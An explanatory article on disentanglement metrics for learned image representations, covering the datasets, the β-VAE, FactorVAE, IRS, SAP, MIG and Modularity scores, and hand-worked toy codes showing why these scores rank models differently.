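# Disentanglement metrics and why they disagree

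## Factors, codes and what a disentanglement score compares

A disentanglement metric measures how well the separate dimensions of a learned representation line up with the separate factors that produced the data. Researchers mostly apply such metrics to neural networks that learn from images without labels. A picture of a small green apple depends on a few factors, including the object's shape, colour, size and position, and researchers hope that a network trained only on pictures will store each one separately. They call such a representation disentangled, and one that mixes the factors entangled. Disentangled representations are attractive because they could be reused for other tasks. A system that stores colour apart from shape should be able to handle a red apple after training only on green ones, and nobody has to know in advance which factors a later task will need.

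Researchers have no agreed definition of disentanglement beyond that intuition. Between 2016 and 2018, various groups proposed at least six scores based on it, and later studies found that these scores often ranked the same models differently.

### From an image to a code

The factors are the known quantities that vary in the data, written v_1 to v_K. An encoder is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes an observation and returns a short list of numbers, the code, with dimensions z_1 to z_D. In the relevant experiments, the observation is typically an image of 64 by 64 pixels and the code has about ten dimensions. Training does not assign factors to dimensions, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether z_3, for example, tracks size, size mixed with position, or nothing.

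Most of the models come from one family, the variational autoencoder or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder returns a small cloud of possible codes for each image: a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension. The procedure draws one code from the cloud and hands it to a second network, the decoder, which tries to rebuild the image. Training maximises

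E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), penalises clouds that stray from a fixed prior p(z), a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a constant β greater than 1. They argued that the tighter limit on what the code can carry pushes the network towards storing independent factors separately, at the price of blurrier pictures. When the time comes to score a VAE, researchers usually take the mean as the code and ignore the spread.

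Before disentanglement scores existed, researchers judged disentanglement by inspecting latent traversals. To produce a traversal, one encodes an image, varies one code dimension in steps (from −3 to 3, say) while holding the others fixed, and decodes each step into a picture. Higgins and colleagues did this with photographs of celebrities. In an ordinary VAE, the dimension that turned the head also changed the person's emotion, glasses and gender. Their β-VAE turned the head with much less change to other attributes. They also noted that there was no general method for quantifying the difference. A year later, *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) still described visual inspection as the standard.

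Inspection can work. On a set of simple 2D shapes, the β that Higgins and colleagues would have chosen by eye closely matched the one that scored best on their metric. But two viewers can disagree about a row of faces, and someone has to look at every dimension of every model, which is impractical with thousands of models. A traversal also tests the decoder, while anyone using the representation for another task will use the encoder's output.

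### Why the scores need labels

A disentanglement score compares two lists instead of relying on a viewer's judgement. Researchers run the encoder on several thousand images whose factor values are recorded, then pair each image's code with its factor values. The score is a statistic of the relation between the codes and the factor values, computed without further use of the images. It therefore requires a dataset with recorded factor values.

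The codes alone are not enough to score disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues considered checking whether the codes' dimensions are independent of one another, but rejected this because classical methods such as principal component analysis also produce uncorrelated dimensions, and those need not match any factor a person would recognise. The problem is not limited to this check. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find the factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

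Some scores require interventions as well as labels. Someone must generate data with one factor held fixed, or deliberately changed, while the others vary, which takes a simulator or a data set complete enough to replace one. Locatello and colleagues separate these scores from a second group, which first tabulates how strongly each factor relates to each code dimension. A later review, *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), divides the second group into scores that train a predictor of the factors and scores that estimate shared information.

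### Where the labels come from

Hardly any natural collection of images records all of its factors, so the field has leaned on a few artificial ones.

| Data set | Factors | Size | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 737,280 images | drawn white shapes on black |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 480,000 images | a rendered object between coloured walls and floor |
| Cars3D | 3 | 17,568 images | rendered car models |
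| SmallNORB | 5 | 48,600 views, two cameras each | photographs of toys |
| MPI3D | 7 | 1,036,800 images in each of three versions | an object on a robot arm, rendered or photographed |

The most widely used is dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, describe as a unit test for disentanglement. Its factors are:

- shape: square, ellipse or heart
- scale: 6 values
- orientation: 40 values
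- horizontal position: 32 values
- vertical position: 32 values

(The creators list colour as a sixth, but it is always white.) Every combination occurs exactly once, and 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 gives the 737,280 images. This completeness matters more than the size because it makes the factors independent when images are drawn at random and lets one intervene on a factor by selecting images. For example, holding scale fixed only requires drawing from the images with that scale. Even so, the labels are not a perfectly fair test of an encoder, because a square looks nearly the same after a quarter turn but has a different orientation label. Higgins and colleagues found that the rotation dimensions of their β-VAE repeated with each shape's symmetry instead of following the orientation label through a full turn.

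Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) has the same complete design, with ten hues each for floor, wall and object, eight scales, four shapes and fifteen orientations. Cars3D comes from *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, in which Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained a network to separate a car's identity from the angles of view.

The other two datasets use real objects. Huang and LeCun (2005), in *The small NORB Dataset, V1.0*, photographed 50 toys with two cameras under 6 lightings, from 9 elevations and 18 angles around the toy, long before the images were used to study disentanglement. For MPI3D, Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a closed rig in which a robot arm moves 3D-printed objects through 40 positions on each of two joints. The other factors are the object's colour, shape and size, the camera's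 height and the background colour. Gondal and colleagues photographed every combination, then rendered the whole set in two versions, one realistic and one crude. The common complaint that disentanglement research rests on synthetic data is therefore slightly overstated, though even the photographs were taken in controlled setups where only the factors chosen by the experimenters vary.

### Three properties under shifting names

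Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, supplied the vocabulary that best describes what the comparison should reward. A code has *modularity* if each of its dimensions carries information about at most one factor. It has *compactness* if each factor is encoded in a single dimension, though they allow a few. It has *explicitness* if a predictor, usually a simple one, can recover the factor values from the code.

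Eastwood and Williams independently arrived at nearly the same three ideas and named them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Their "disentanglement" is modularity alone, so a high disentanglement score in a paper may refer to all three properties or only to modularity. They measure informativeness as a prediction error, so lower is better. Ridgeway and Mozer also proposed a metric for modularity, called the Modularity score, which can differ from how modular a representation actually is.

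The groups disagree about whether disentanglement should require compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer would drop it from the definition. They give the example of an object's orientation θ. If θ is stored as a single number, 359° and 1° are at opposite ends of the scale although they look almost alike. Storing it as the pair (sin θ, cos θ) puts them close together, so the pair is the better representation even though it is less compact. They add that forcing a network towards a minimal code can trap its training in poor solutions. Carbonneau and colleagues agree, citing factors such as a speaker's voice, which nobody would expect to fit in one number. Eastwood and Williams keep completeness as a criterion, but concede that a model with a standard Gaussian prior will probably spread a circular factor over more than one dimension. Two metrics may therefore score the pair differently and both be working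 as intended.

Explicitness depends on the model that reads the code. Ridgeway and Mozer compare two codes that both determine a two-valued factor completely, but a straight line separates the two values only in the first. The second code carries the same information but needs more processing by the model that uses it. A score that uses linear regression will therefore rate the second code differently from one that uses decision trees.

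### Tables, bits and rankings

Many scores start from a *factor-code matrix*, which has a row for each factor, a column for each code dimension, and a number in each cell for how strongly the two are related. (Some papers swap rows and columns.) In a modular code, each column has at most one large entry, and in a compact code, each row has only one. A rule called the *aggregation* then reduces the matrix to a single score. Two scores can use the same matrix with different aggregations, or different matrices with the same aggregation.

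The cells often contain mutual information, which is defined using entropy. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, H(v) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the values it can take. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing another variable reduces that uncertainty, I(v; z) = H(v) − H(v|z). If the four values are 0 to 3 and a code dimension reveals only whether the value is at least 2, the mutual information between the factor and the dimension is 1 bit. Real codes are continuous, so researchers first sort each dimension's values into bins, commonly 20, and the estimate depends somewhat on the number of bins.

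Rank correlation compares two scores by measuring how closely their orderings of the same models agree, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. Suppose one score ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. They agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Spearman's coefficient, which uses differences in position, is 0.5 for the same example. Values from studies that use different coefficients are therefore not directly comparable.

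### Four codes to carry along

Ridgeway and Mozer illustrate their three properties with sixteen tiny codes drawn as scatter plots. This section uses four codes, all small enough to score by hand. The two factors, s (size) and c (colour), are independent, and each takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, which makes sixteen equally likely combinations. The middle columns of the table show each code's factor-code matrix, in bits of mutual information, with the dimensions in order.

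| Name | Code | Bits about s | Bits about c | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (s, c) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicated | (s, s, c, c) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Packed | (4s+c, constant) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | no | yes | not to a linear reader |
| Rotated | (s+c, s−c) | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.66, 0.66 | no | no | yes |

Everyone agrees that the separate code is ideal. The duplicated code stores each factor twice, so it is overcomplete, meaning it has more dimensions than factors. Whether the extra copies are a fault depends on how much one values compactness.

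The packed code stores both factors in its first dimension, z_1, and leaves the second unused. Both factors can still be recovered exactly. If z_1 is 11, for example, dividing by 4 gives s = 2 with a remainder of c = 3. A linear function of z_1 tracks s closely but c hardly at all, so recovering both requires a nonlinear model, such as a decision tree. Carbonneau and colleagues use this kind of case to show that a compact code is not necessarily modular. A modular code must be compact, however, if it has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors and represents every factor.

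The rotated code is the separate code turned by 45 degrees (also stretched and flipped, which makes no difference here). Each dimension alone reveals little about either factor. The sum s+c has an entropy of 2.66 bits, of which 2 bits remain once s is known, because c is still unknown, so s+c and s share 0.66 bits. Together, though, the two dimensions determine both factors, since s is half of z_1 + z_2 and c is half of z_1 − z_2. A matrix that treats one dimension at a time cannot show this, so explicitness has to be measured separately. Carbonneau and colleagues hold that a good metric should disregard such a rotation, which existing metrics do not. The rotated code also shows why the labels are needed. Its two dimensions have zero correlation, just like those of the separate code, so a correlation check on the codes alone could not tell the two apart.

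## 2016 to 2018: scores that guess which factor was held fixed

The first numerical protocol for comparing models appeared a year before the β-VAE paper, in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016). They trained a classifier on the codes of image pairs that differed in a single factor, to identify which factor had changed. The task is easy if each factor has its own code dimension, because only that dimension changes.

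Higgins and colleagues used the squares, ellipses and hearts that later became dSprites. For each pair, their program picked a shape, drew a scale, a rotation and a position, and then changed one of these to a new value. The classifier received the absolute difference between the two codes, divided by its largest entry, and chose among scale, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position, but not shape. A VAE with β = 4 scored about as well as the true factor values. An untrained VAE, VAEs with β = 0 or β = 1 and the raw pixels all did significantly worse. Higgins and colleagues also trained models on roughly 55% of the images, leaving out combinations such as small squares, and computed the score only on the missing combinations. The model with β = 4 still did well.

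### The β-VAE score

The published version of 2017 turns the design around. One factor now stays the same while all the others change, and the classifier has to name the one that stayed the same. To make one example for the classifier, Higgins and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose one of the K factors at random, say size.
2. Draw two sets of factor values that agree on size and are otherwise independent, and produce an image from each.
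3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference of the codes, dimension by dimension.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for L pairs and average the differences.

The result is a list of D numbers,

(1/L) Σ |z⁽ˡ⁾ − z′⁽ˡ⁾|, summed over the pairs l = 1 to L,

and its label is the factor chosen in step 1. A linear classifier learns from many such examples. Its accuracy on new ones is the β-VAE score.

The separate code (s, c) from the previous section shows why this works. Two whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 3 differ by 1.25 on average, so the averaged differences are close to (0, 1.25) when size is fixed and (1.25, 0) when colour is fixed. A straight line separates the two cases, so the score is 1. Averaging is needed because the factor that isn't fixed also matches in a quarter of the pairs, and a single such pair gives (0, 0) whichever factor was fixed.

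Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier because it is weak. A deep network might learn to identify the fixed factor even from a thoroughly mixed code, and the accuracy would then reflect the network's own ability to separate the factors. They used differences between codes, instead of the codes themselves, to make the classifier's inputs less variable and less dependent on the particular images. Because independent dimensions need not match any recognisable factor, they wanted the score to cover interpretability as well as independence, and they took a simple classifier's success as evidence of interpretability.

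### What the first table of scores shows

The paper compares β-VAE with several other ways of getting a code from the same images. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Its training also ties some of the generator's inputs to visible features of the output. DC-IGN is partially supervised and reserves specific code dimensions for specific factors. PCA and ICA (principal and independent component analysis) are classical linear methods. The last column comes from a separate test in the same paper, in which linear classifiers were trained to recover the actual value of each factor, this time including shape.

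| Code | β-VAE score (%) | Factor values recovered (%, average of five factors) |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 100 | not reported |
| DC-IGN | 99.3 ± 0.1 | 40.0 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 43.0 |
| PCA, ten components | 84.9 ± 0.4 | 41.3 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 ± 0.9 | 28.6 |
| VAE | 61.6 ± 0.5 | 21.8 |
| Raw pixels | 45.8 ± 0.8 | not reported |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1 ± 2.5 | 20.4 |
| ICA | 42.0 ± 10.6 | 30.5 |

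Random guessing among four factors would give 25%, so a network with random weights already scores well above chance. Chance accuracy depends on the number of factors (it is 50% for two), which makes scores from different data sets hard to compare.

PCA's score is odd because it beats both InfoGAN and the ordinary VAE by a wide margin, even though Higgins and colleagues had named PCA as a method whose dimensions generally fail to line up with the factors. This is probably partly because a linear classifier can add up several dimensions. If horizontal position is spread over four components, all four differences shrink when horizontal position is fixed, and the classifier can detect this from their sum. PCA did capture position well enough for linear classifiers in the separate test to recover each position coordinate about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for β-VAE.

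The last column ranks the models differently. DC-IGN beats PCA by 14 points on the β-VAE score but is slightly worse at recovering values. For β-VAE, the classifier identified the fixed factor 99% of the time, but a linear classifier found the right orientation, out of 40, only 20% of the time. The symmetric shapes explain part of this gap, but even without them a high score would not require the values to be recoverable. A code that records only whether s is at least 2 and whether c is at least 2 loses half the information about each factor. It still gets a perfect β-VAE score, because its first dimension never changes when size is fixed and its second never changes when colour is fixed. The score therefore measures almost nothing of what Ridgeway and Mozer call explicitness.

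The small error margins also cover only the better half of the results. Higgins and colleagues trained each model ten times, scored each copy three times and discarded the lowest fifteen of the thirty scores to remove a few runs in which training had diverged. As a result, a method that worked in only five of its ten runs would have looked as good as one that worked in all ten. The ICA figure was also computed differently, because memory limits forced them to run ICA on two shapes at a time and average the scores.

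### A perfect score with a factor missing

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, tried to fix the β-VAE score. They objected that it depends on how the classifier is trained, and that a linear classifier can succeed even when a factor is spread over several dimensions. Their most serious objection was that the score can reach 100% even when the code has lost one of the factors.

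Kim and Mnih found a model that scored 100% on four factors even though it had ignored one of them. Its traversals on dSprites showed that it had captured horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but not orientation. The classifier can still identify orientation by elimination. When scale or either position is fixed, the average difference in the corresponding dimension is near zero. When orientation is fixed, none of the three averages is near zero, so a classifier that predicts orientation in that case is always right.

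The effect is even stronger with two factors. The code (s, constant) contains no information about colour, yet it gets a perfect score. The average difference in its first dimension is 0 when size is fixed and about 1.25 when colour is fixed, so a threshold between those values always identifies the fixed factor.

Kim and Mnih also found this problem in practice when they scored a range of β-VAEs on dSprites. The older score gave higher values than their own, and they confirmed by inspecting the models that those values were inflated.

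### The FactorVAE score

Their replacement takes its name from FactorVAE, a model they introduced in the same paper, but it applies to any encoder. (The model is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between code dimensions.) The score keeps the idea of fixing a factor and drops the trained classifier:

1. Encode a large random sample of images and record the standard deviation of each code dimension.
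2. Choose a factor, fix it at a random value and draw a batch of images in which all the other factors vary.
3. Encode the batch, divide each dimension by its standard deviation from step 1 and compute its variance within the batch.
4. Note which dimension has the smallest variance. That dimension and the chosen factor together make one vote.

Many repetitions fill a table of votes, where V_jk counts how often dimension j had the smallest variance while factor k was fixed. Each dimension then stands for the factor with which it collected the most votes. The score is the share of votes that this rule gets right,

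Σ_j max_k V_jk / Σ_j Σ_k V_jk,

apart from the detail that one normally learns the rule on one set of votes and tests it on another. Since the rule follows directly from the counts, there is no learning rate, initialisation or stopping point to choose.

The division in step 3 prevents a dimension from being chosen just because its values are small. Suppose an encoder returns s with a little noise in the first dimension and c/10 in the second. With size fixed, the noise might leave a variance of 0.02 in the first dimension. The second dimension has a variance of only 0.0125 even though colour varies freely, so comparing the raw variances picks the wrong dimension. After division, the first dimension's value is about 0.016 and the second's is 1.

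The model without orientation no longer gets a perfect score. When orientation is fixed, no dimension's variance falls, so chance determines which dimension has the smallest variance, and the vote goes to one that already represents another factor. The classifier is wrong on the quarter of votes where orientation was fixed, so the score cannot exceed 75%. With K factors, one missing and the rest cleanly separated, the score is (K − 1)/K.

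In Kim and Mnih's early experiments on dSprites, with ten random seeds per setting, their own model, FactorVAE, beat β-VAE on both scores. At the models' best settings, FactorVAE's reconstruction error was around 40, compared with more than 60 for β-VAE. Like Higgins and colleagues, Kim and Mnih had designed both the score and the model that did best on it, although their model also did best on the rival score. Both scores again left out shape, because neither model could represent a factor with separate categories.

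Locatello and colleagues later fixed the settings of both scores in a shared software library, and these became the usual ones. For the β-VAE score, each example averages 64 pairs, and a logistic regression with default settings is trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 5,000 new ones. This requires encoding 1.92 million images, more than twice as many as dSprites contains. For the FactorVAE score, each vote uses a batch of 64 images, with 10,000 votes for training and 5,000 for testing. Locatello and colleagues estimate the overall variances from 10,000 random images and exclude every dimension whose variance is below 0.05. This is necessary because VAEs often leave some dimensions unused. An unused dimension barely varies, and dividing one tiny variance by another gives an erratic number that could easily be the smallest.

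### The largest shift

Both scores depend on averages over random changes. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinovic and colleagues (2019) used the theory of causality to study the worst case instead. They asked how far a code dimension can move when someone deliberately changes nuisance factors, which are the factors that dimension is not supposed to carry. A nuisance change that is rare in the training data hardly affects an average, but it could matter a great deal in a new setting where it is common.

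Their Interventional Robustness Score, or IRS, does not involve a classifier. For a code dimension z_d and a factor v_i, the calculation runs like this:

1. Fix v_i at some value and average z_d over all settings of the other factors.
2. Keep v_i where it is, set the other factors to particular values as well, and measure how far z_d moves from that average. Record the largest move that any setting produces.
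3. Repeat this for the different values of v_i and average the largest moves.
4. Divide by the largest move that z_d makes when no factor is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

A value of 1 means that nothing except v_i moves the dimension. Each dimension's score is its highest value across the factors, and the score for the whole code is an average of these that gives unused dimensions zero weight. Because the metric uses the largest move, a single extreme image can determine the result.

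### The four codes

The example codes are simple enough to work out every score by hand. The table assumes that the codes have no noise and that the β-VAE score uses averages over 64 pairs.

| Code | 2016 protocol | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 0.5 | about 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
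| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first three score columns, 0.5 is what blind guessing would achieve with two factors. For IRS it has no such meaning.

The duplicated code, which stores size in both of its first two dimensions, gets a perfect score on all of these metrics. When size is held fixed, both dimensions are constant, and the FactorVAE metric counts a vote for size whichever one it picks. These scores therefore measure modularity but not compactness.

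The scores disagree on the packed code, whose first dimension is 4s + c. With size fixed, only c varies, and the average difference is 1.25. With colour fixed, only 4s varies, and the average difference is 5. Averages over 64 pairs stay so close to these values that a threshold at 2 almost never fails to separate the two cases. The linear classifier therefore identifies the fixed factor almost every time from one dimension that encodes both factors, and the β-VAE score is about 1 for a code that is not modular at all.

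The FactorVAE score avoids this because it uses only the position of the smallest variance. With the constant dimension excluded, that position is always the first dimension, so half the votes are wrong and the score is 0.5. The 2016 protocol also gives 0.5, because dividing each difference by its largest entry turns every change in the packed code into (1, 0), whichever factor caused it. The published β-VAE score is therefore higher for this code than the score from the version it replaced.

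IRS gives an intermediate score of 0.8. With size fixed, the average of 4s + c is 4s + 1.5, and changing the colour moves the dimension at most 1.5 from that average. With nothing fixed, the average is 7.5 and the largest move from it is also 7.5, so the score is 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.8. Colour is fully recoverable from this dimension but accounts for only a small part of its range, which is what IRS measures. In the rotated code, colour can move s + c by 1.5 out of a possible 3, so the score is 0.5.

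For the rotated code, fixing either factor leaves both dimensions with an average difference of 1.25, so the classifier does no better than chance. This depends on the two factors having the same range. If colour took the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, the average differences would be (2.5, 2.5) with size fixed and (1.25, 1.25) with colour fixed, and the β-VAE score would rise from chance to almost 1 even though the code would be just as mixed. The FactorVAE score would stay at 0.5, since the two dimensions would still tie. But *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes an entangled code that gets a FactorVAE score of 1.

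### Data that allow a factor to be fixed

These scores require control over the factors when drawing images, which limits where they can be used. In the conclusion of *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih concede that holding one factor fixed may be impossible when a data set lacks some combinations of factors. They add that their score is unsuitable when factors are not independent. For example, if large objects in a collection are mostly red, choosing images of large objects also narrows the range of colours. The colour dimension may then have the smallest variance even though size is the fixed factor, so a code that separates the two perfectly can lose votes because of how the data were collected.

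## 2017 to 2018: SAP, the mutual information gap and the Modularity score

Three scores from 2017 and 2018 do not use interventions, which require large amounts of varied data, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out. Instead, researchers encode one random sample of labelled images and use it to fill the factor-code matrix from the first section. The sample can come from any labelled collection, and 10,000 images are usually enough.

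### SAP: the best dimension against the runner-up

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, wanted a score that agreed with what they saw in latent traversals. In their experiments the β-VAE score often did not, and it also depended on the choice of classifier. They called their alternative Separated Attribute Predictability, or SAP. It takes two steps:

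1. For every factor and every code dimension, predict the factor from that dimension alone and record how well the prediction works.
2. For every factor, subtract the second-best result from the best. SAP is the average of these differences.

If a factor is numerical, the predictor is a straight line and the matrix entry is

R² = Cov(z_j, v_k)² / (Var(z_j) · Var(v_k)),

the share of the factor's variance that the line explains. If a factor consists of categories, they place one or more thresholds on the dimension and record the balanced accuracy, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. A dimension that hardly varies gets 0. The subtraction is there because a high best result does not rule out that other dimensions capture the factor too.

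Kumar and colleagues describe SAP as free of classifier training, although the set of thresholds it uses for a categorical factor is a small classifier. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, object that categorical factors need a classifier for every pair of factor and dimension, or fifty for five factors and ten dimensions. The scores for numerical and categorical factors are also on different scales. A useless dimension has an R² of 0 for a numerical factor, but it still guesses a two-valued factor correctly half the time. A perfect code can therefore reach a gap of 1 on a numerical factor but only 0.5 on a two-valued one, as long as some other dimension is active.

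The first experiment compared ordinary VAEs and β-VAEs with DIP-VAE, a model from the same paper that adds a penalty on correlation between code dimensions. Version I penalises correlation between the encoder's means, and version II between codes drawn at random from the encoder's output. These are the results on dSprites:

| Model | β-VAE score (%) | SAP | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
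| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weak penalty | 95.3 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, strong penalty | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-I ranks first on the β-VAE score and fourth on SAP, while the β-VAE with β = 60 ranks third on the β-VAE score and first on SAP. Kumar and colleagues looked at the traversals of both models and agreed with SAP's ranking, although every image from the β = 60 model looked like a hazy blob. Their reading of a few traversals is the only evidence that SAP, which they invented, is the better score. They explained the disagreement by the fact that DIP-VAE-I pushes every dimension to stay active. The code has more dimensions than dSprites has factors, so some factors end up spread over several dimensions. SAP penalises that and the β-VAE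 score doesn't, so much of the disagreement in this table may simply be about compactness.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the β-VAE score and SAP again ranked the models differently. Of six models, the β-VAE with β = 32 had the lowest β-VAE score (6.4%) and the second-highest SAP (3.72, presumably a percentage, since SAP cannot exceed 1).

Kumar and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of SAP. The score can be high even when one dimension captures two factors, though they expected this mostly when the factors are correlated. It can also be low when disentanglement is good, because two dimensions may both follow the same factor and nothing else. For that case, they suggested grouping correlated dimensions before filling the matrix. They did not discuss the limits of fitting a straight line, which later tests with nonlinear codes exposed.

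### MIG: the same gap, measured in bits

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, objected to all classifier-based scores as ad hoc and too sensitive to arbitrary settings. They trained 20 ordinary VAEs and computed the β-VAE score for each at different values of L, the number of pairs that go into each averaged difference. As L grew, the accuracies rose, the gaps between models shrank and their ranking changed. A researcher could therefore change which model ranks first by changing L, even though L is not a property of the models.

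Published results partly support this complaint. Higgins and colleagues reported a β-VAE score of 99.2% for β = 4 on dSprites, while Kumar and colleagues got 80.7%. The networks and their training may also have differed, so we can't tell from the two tables alone how much of the gap comes from the score.

Chen and colleagues replaced the classifier with mutual information. Their mutual information gap, MIG, is

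MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k)] / H(v_k),

where, for each factor v_k, z_a is the dimension that shares the most information with it and z_b the dimension that shares the second most. The aggregation is the same as SAP's. Only the matrix changes, and mutual information can detect relations that a straight line misses.

Dividing by each factor's entropy puts all factors on the same scale. A dimension cannot share more information with a factor than the factor's own entropy, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and a factor with 3 values counts as much as one with 40. Do and Tran consider this a drawback because it favours unbalanced factors. An attribute that appears in 1% of photographs has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, yet it gets the same weight as a position with 5 bits of entropy.

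Chen and colleagues considered averaging the highest mutual information values without subtracting anything, but gave two reasons for using the gap. First, every dimension of a rotated code holds a fair amount of information about several factors, and subtracting the second-highest value penalizes this. Second, they thought that once one dimension reliably models a factor, no other dimension needs to, which is an explicit demand for compactness.

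Before using MIG, Chen and colleagues compared it with the β-VAE score on 200 β-VAEs with different values of β and different random starts. The two scores agreed on the best models but disagreed on some of the lower-ranked ones. The model they disagreed on most ranked above 75% of the others by the β-VAE score but above only 26% by MIG. Chen and colleagues plotted this model's dimensions against the factors and found that only scale had its own dimension. The two position factors were mixed, and two dimensions both tracked rotation, turning the shape in opposite directions. They concluded that the β-VAE score was wrong about this model. The mixed position factors support that conclusion under any definition of disentanglement, but the duplicated rotation dimensions count against the model only under definitions that require compactness.

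They then used MIG to rank training methods on dSprites and a set of synthetic 3D faces. As with the earlier scores, the top method came from the metric's own designers. Their model, β-TCVAE, had the highest median MIG, although about half of its runs could still do poorly. It splits the VAE's penalty into three parts and increases only the one for statistical dependence between dimensions, which FactorVAE also penalises.

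The best β-TCVAE on dSprites had a MIG of 0.53 and the best β-VAE 0.50, out of a maximum of 1. Chen and colleagues inspected models with different scores and found that in those near 0.5, each dimension already seemed to follow one factor. Part of the shortfall comes from the symmetric shapes, whose orientation labels no encoder can fully recover. A score of 1 would also require each dimension to take a few sharp values instead of a smooth spread, and VAE training penalises such values.

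### The Modularity score: rival factors for each dimension

Ridgeway and Mozer did not want to require compactness, so their Modularity score compares the matrix entries across factors for each dimension, rather than across dimensions for each factor. They give the example of an angle stored as its sine and cosine. By symmetry, the two dimensions share equal amounts of information with the angle, so MIG, which subtracts the second-highest dimension's mutual information from the highest, gives that factor a gap of zero.

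Their Modularity score therefore takes one code dimension at a time and looks for rival factors. Write m_k for the mutual information between the dimension and factor v_k, and θ for the largest of these values. An ideally modular dimension would have θ for its strongest factor and 0 for all the others. Ridgeway and Mozer call this ideal the template, with entries t_k, and measure the distance from it:

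δ = Σ_k (m_k − t_k)² / (θ² (K − 1)).

Each dimension's score is 1 − δ, and the Modularity score is the average over dimensions. It is 1 if every dimension is informative about only one factor, and 0 if every dimension is equally informative about all factors.

Dividing by K − 1 makes the score lenient when there are many factors. If a dimension holds 2 bits of information about each of two factors and none about three others, then δ = 2²/(2² × 4) = 0.25 and the dimension scores 0.75, although it mixes two factors evenly. The same mixture would score 0 if there were only two factors. A code can therefore have a Modularity score of 0.8 even when no dimension encodes only one factor.

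The score also does not penalize a code for losing factors. The code (s, constant) gets 1 if one leaves out the constant dimension, while SAP and MIG both give 0.5. Ridgeway and Mozer knew this and paired the score with a second one for explicitness. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression on the whole code to tell images with that value from all others, and record the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the value above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The explicitness score is the average AUC over all values of all factors. They also tried an RBF network, which is a nonlinear classifier, but found logistic regression more robust.

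Ridgeway and Mozer first used their modularity and explicitness scores on small NORB and on a set of video-game characters with seven factors, such as hair, armour and weapon. Their networks trained on labels from an oracle, which grouped images by similarity on one factor without naming it. Their own training objective, based on the F statistic, gave the best modularity on both data sets. When they tested β-VAE on the game characters, modularity improved and explicitness got worse as β increased. Ridgeway and Mozer believed nobody had reported this trade-off before, and a single combined score could have hidden it. Their own networks beat every β-VAE on both scores, but they conceded that the comparison was not quite fair, because β-VAE trains without labels.

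Eastwood and Williams made a similar separation in the same year with their DCI framework of three scores.

### The four codes

The example codes show how much the two ways of reading the matrix differ. SAP here uses the linear R², and all entries are exact.

| Code | SAP | MIG | Modularity score | Explicitness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
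| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

In the duplicated code, two dimensions predict size perfectly, so the gap between the best and second-best dimensions for size is zero under both SAP and MIG. The Modularity score evaluates each of the four dimensions separately, and because each encodes only one factor, the code receives the maximum score.

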